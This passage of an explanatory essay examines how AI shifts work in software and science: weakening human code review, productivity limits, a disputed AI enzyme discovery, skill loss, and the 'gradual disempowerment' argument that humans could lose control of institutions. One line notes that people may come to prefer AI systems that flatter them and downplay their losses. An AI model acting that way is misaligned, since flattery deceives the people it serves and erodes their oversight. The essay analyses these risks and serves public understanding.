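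This did not obviously lower quality, as developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before. That is reassuring but limited evidence, because a security flaw or confusing design may cause no trouble for years. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, with unlimited AI tools and a lot of new code. In its older code, the gain from adopting AI was small enough to be due to chance.

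Public software projects show a similar but less certain trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the share was typically eight percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappears when the analysis weights contributors equally, so it may come from a few very active ones. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the share of changes reviewed by people fell below 30 per cent, but it was already only about 50 per cent before such agents existed.

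Faster coding also doesn't produce proportionally more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. In a simple model where the stages of a project follow one another, these figures would be consistent with writing code taking about 36 per cent of the work and the rest going no faster. Even instant coding would then increase releases by only about 56 per cent. The rest includes testing, design and deciding what customers want, so human review is probably only one of the limits.

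Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Backlogs may grow because an AI system can suggest a hundred experiments in an afternoon, while a laboratory may need months to run one. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI systems, carried out the study with MIT FutureTech, but they have no obvious commercial reason to report a growing backlog.

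### How much of a discovery is human?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, equivalent to ten years of full-time work for one person.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

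The dispute is hard to settle because a discovery has several parts. Biologists collected the DNA and built the databases, and the agents did the reading. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, and finding out will require laboratory work. It is still unclear who knew what to look for. The agents mostly supplied speed if Anthropic's staff told them which features would be interesting, but they did much of what a senior biologist does if they worked that out themselves.

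Anthropic could reduce the doubt by publishing every instruction its staff gave and repeating the search without the specific hints. If the agents still found the enzymes, the human contribution to this step would be small. Claude might still have learned the relevant clues from published papers, but human scientists learn from papers too.

### Approval without understanding

A person who approves work is supposed to take responsibility for it, which means little if she has not understood it. In He's study, human reviewers approved about half of the changes without comment. Some may have read every line and found nothing wrong, but the records would look the same if they had approved the changes without reading them.

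Omissions in AI advice are especially hard to notice. A doctor can spot a dangerous drug on an AI's list of recommendations by reading it, but to notice a missing blood test she has to work out for herself what the list should contain, which is the work the AI was supposed to save her. Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors in AI medical advice.

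He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes need no human reviewer, and track which code people no longer read. A company could also plant known mistakes in a sample of the work and count how many its reviewers catch. AI can also help as a second reviewer. Wu and colleagues found that models from different companies checked one another better than models from a single company checked their own work, provided a strong model made the final decision. An AI reviewer may catch more errors than a tired person would, but it doesn't help anyone at the company understand the product better.

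Reliance on AI may also make people worse at the job. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues found that after doctors began using AI to find growths in the bowel, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the fall. Some skills, such as fast long division, can be lost with little harm, but the loss matters when an organisation depends on the same people to catch the AI's errors. In the earlier example, a doctor who forgets how to read scans can no longer correct the AI on the 12 that only she got right.

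Junior staff may never acquire the skill to review AI's work. If AI does the routine work that people used to learn from, a firm saves money now but has no experienced reviewers in ten years. It could pay juniors to practise without AI, but a competitor that doesn't would have lower costs.

### Gradual disempowerment

That kind of pressure is central to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI system trying to seize power. At present, institutions serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people. Firms need workers and wage-earning customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century.

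If AI does the work, institutions no longer need people to do it, and people's deliberate influence over institutions, such as through strikes and votes, weakens as well. Strikes have no effect when employers don't need the workers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion. People might stay comfortable but lose their say over the future. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford to live.

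He's company took a small step in this direction when its managers chose to let human review fall behind to meet a target. They could still reverse that decision, but Kulveit and colleagues expect such decisions to become harder to reverse as more firms make them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own the companies and could tax the machines. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60. AI then triples production to 300, but workers' earnings fall to 30. A 30 per cent tax on the other 270 would raise 81, more than workers earned before. The tax could replace their lost wages, but workers would have nothing they could threaten to withhold if the government stopped paying them.

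The same reply argues that power is more likely to end up with a few owners and officials than to slip away from everyone. This group would be small enough to reach agreements and, if AI were safe, would have truthful AI advisers. This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but the rest of the population would still lose power. The reply also says that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the systems' goals really matched people's, but developers can't yet ensure that they do.

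A third objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, but this holds only if people notice the problem while they still have influence. At He's company, the number of completed changes kept rising as human review declined, so anyone watching that number alone would have seen only success. A related danger, acknowledged in the reply, is that people may come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down what they are losing.

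The warning also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment that assume uninterrupted technological progress. War, regulation or public resistance could interrupt that progress. So far, though, AI has mostly improved faster than forecasters expected.

Pensioners show that people can keep their influence after they stop working, because they vote and own property. But they live among workers who expect to retire and want the same protection. Countries with large oil revenues may be a closer comparison. Many governments that don't need to tax their citizens' work have given those citizens little power. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.
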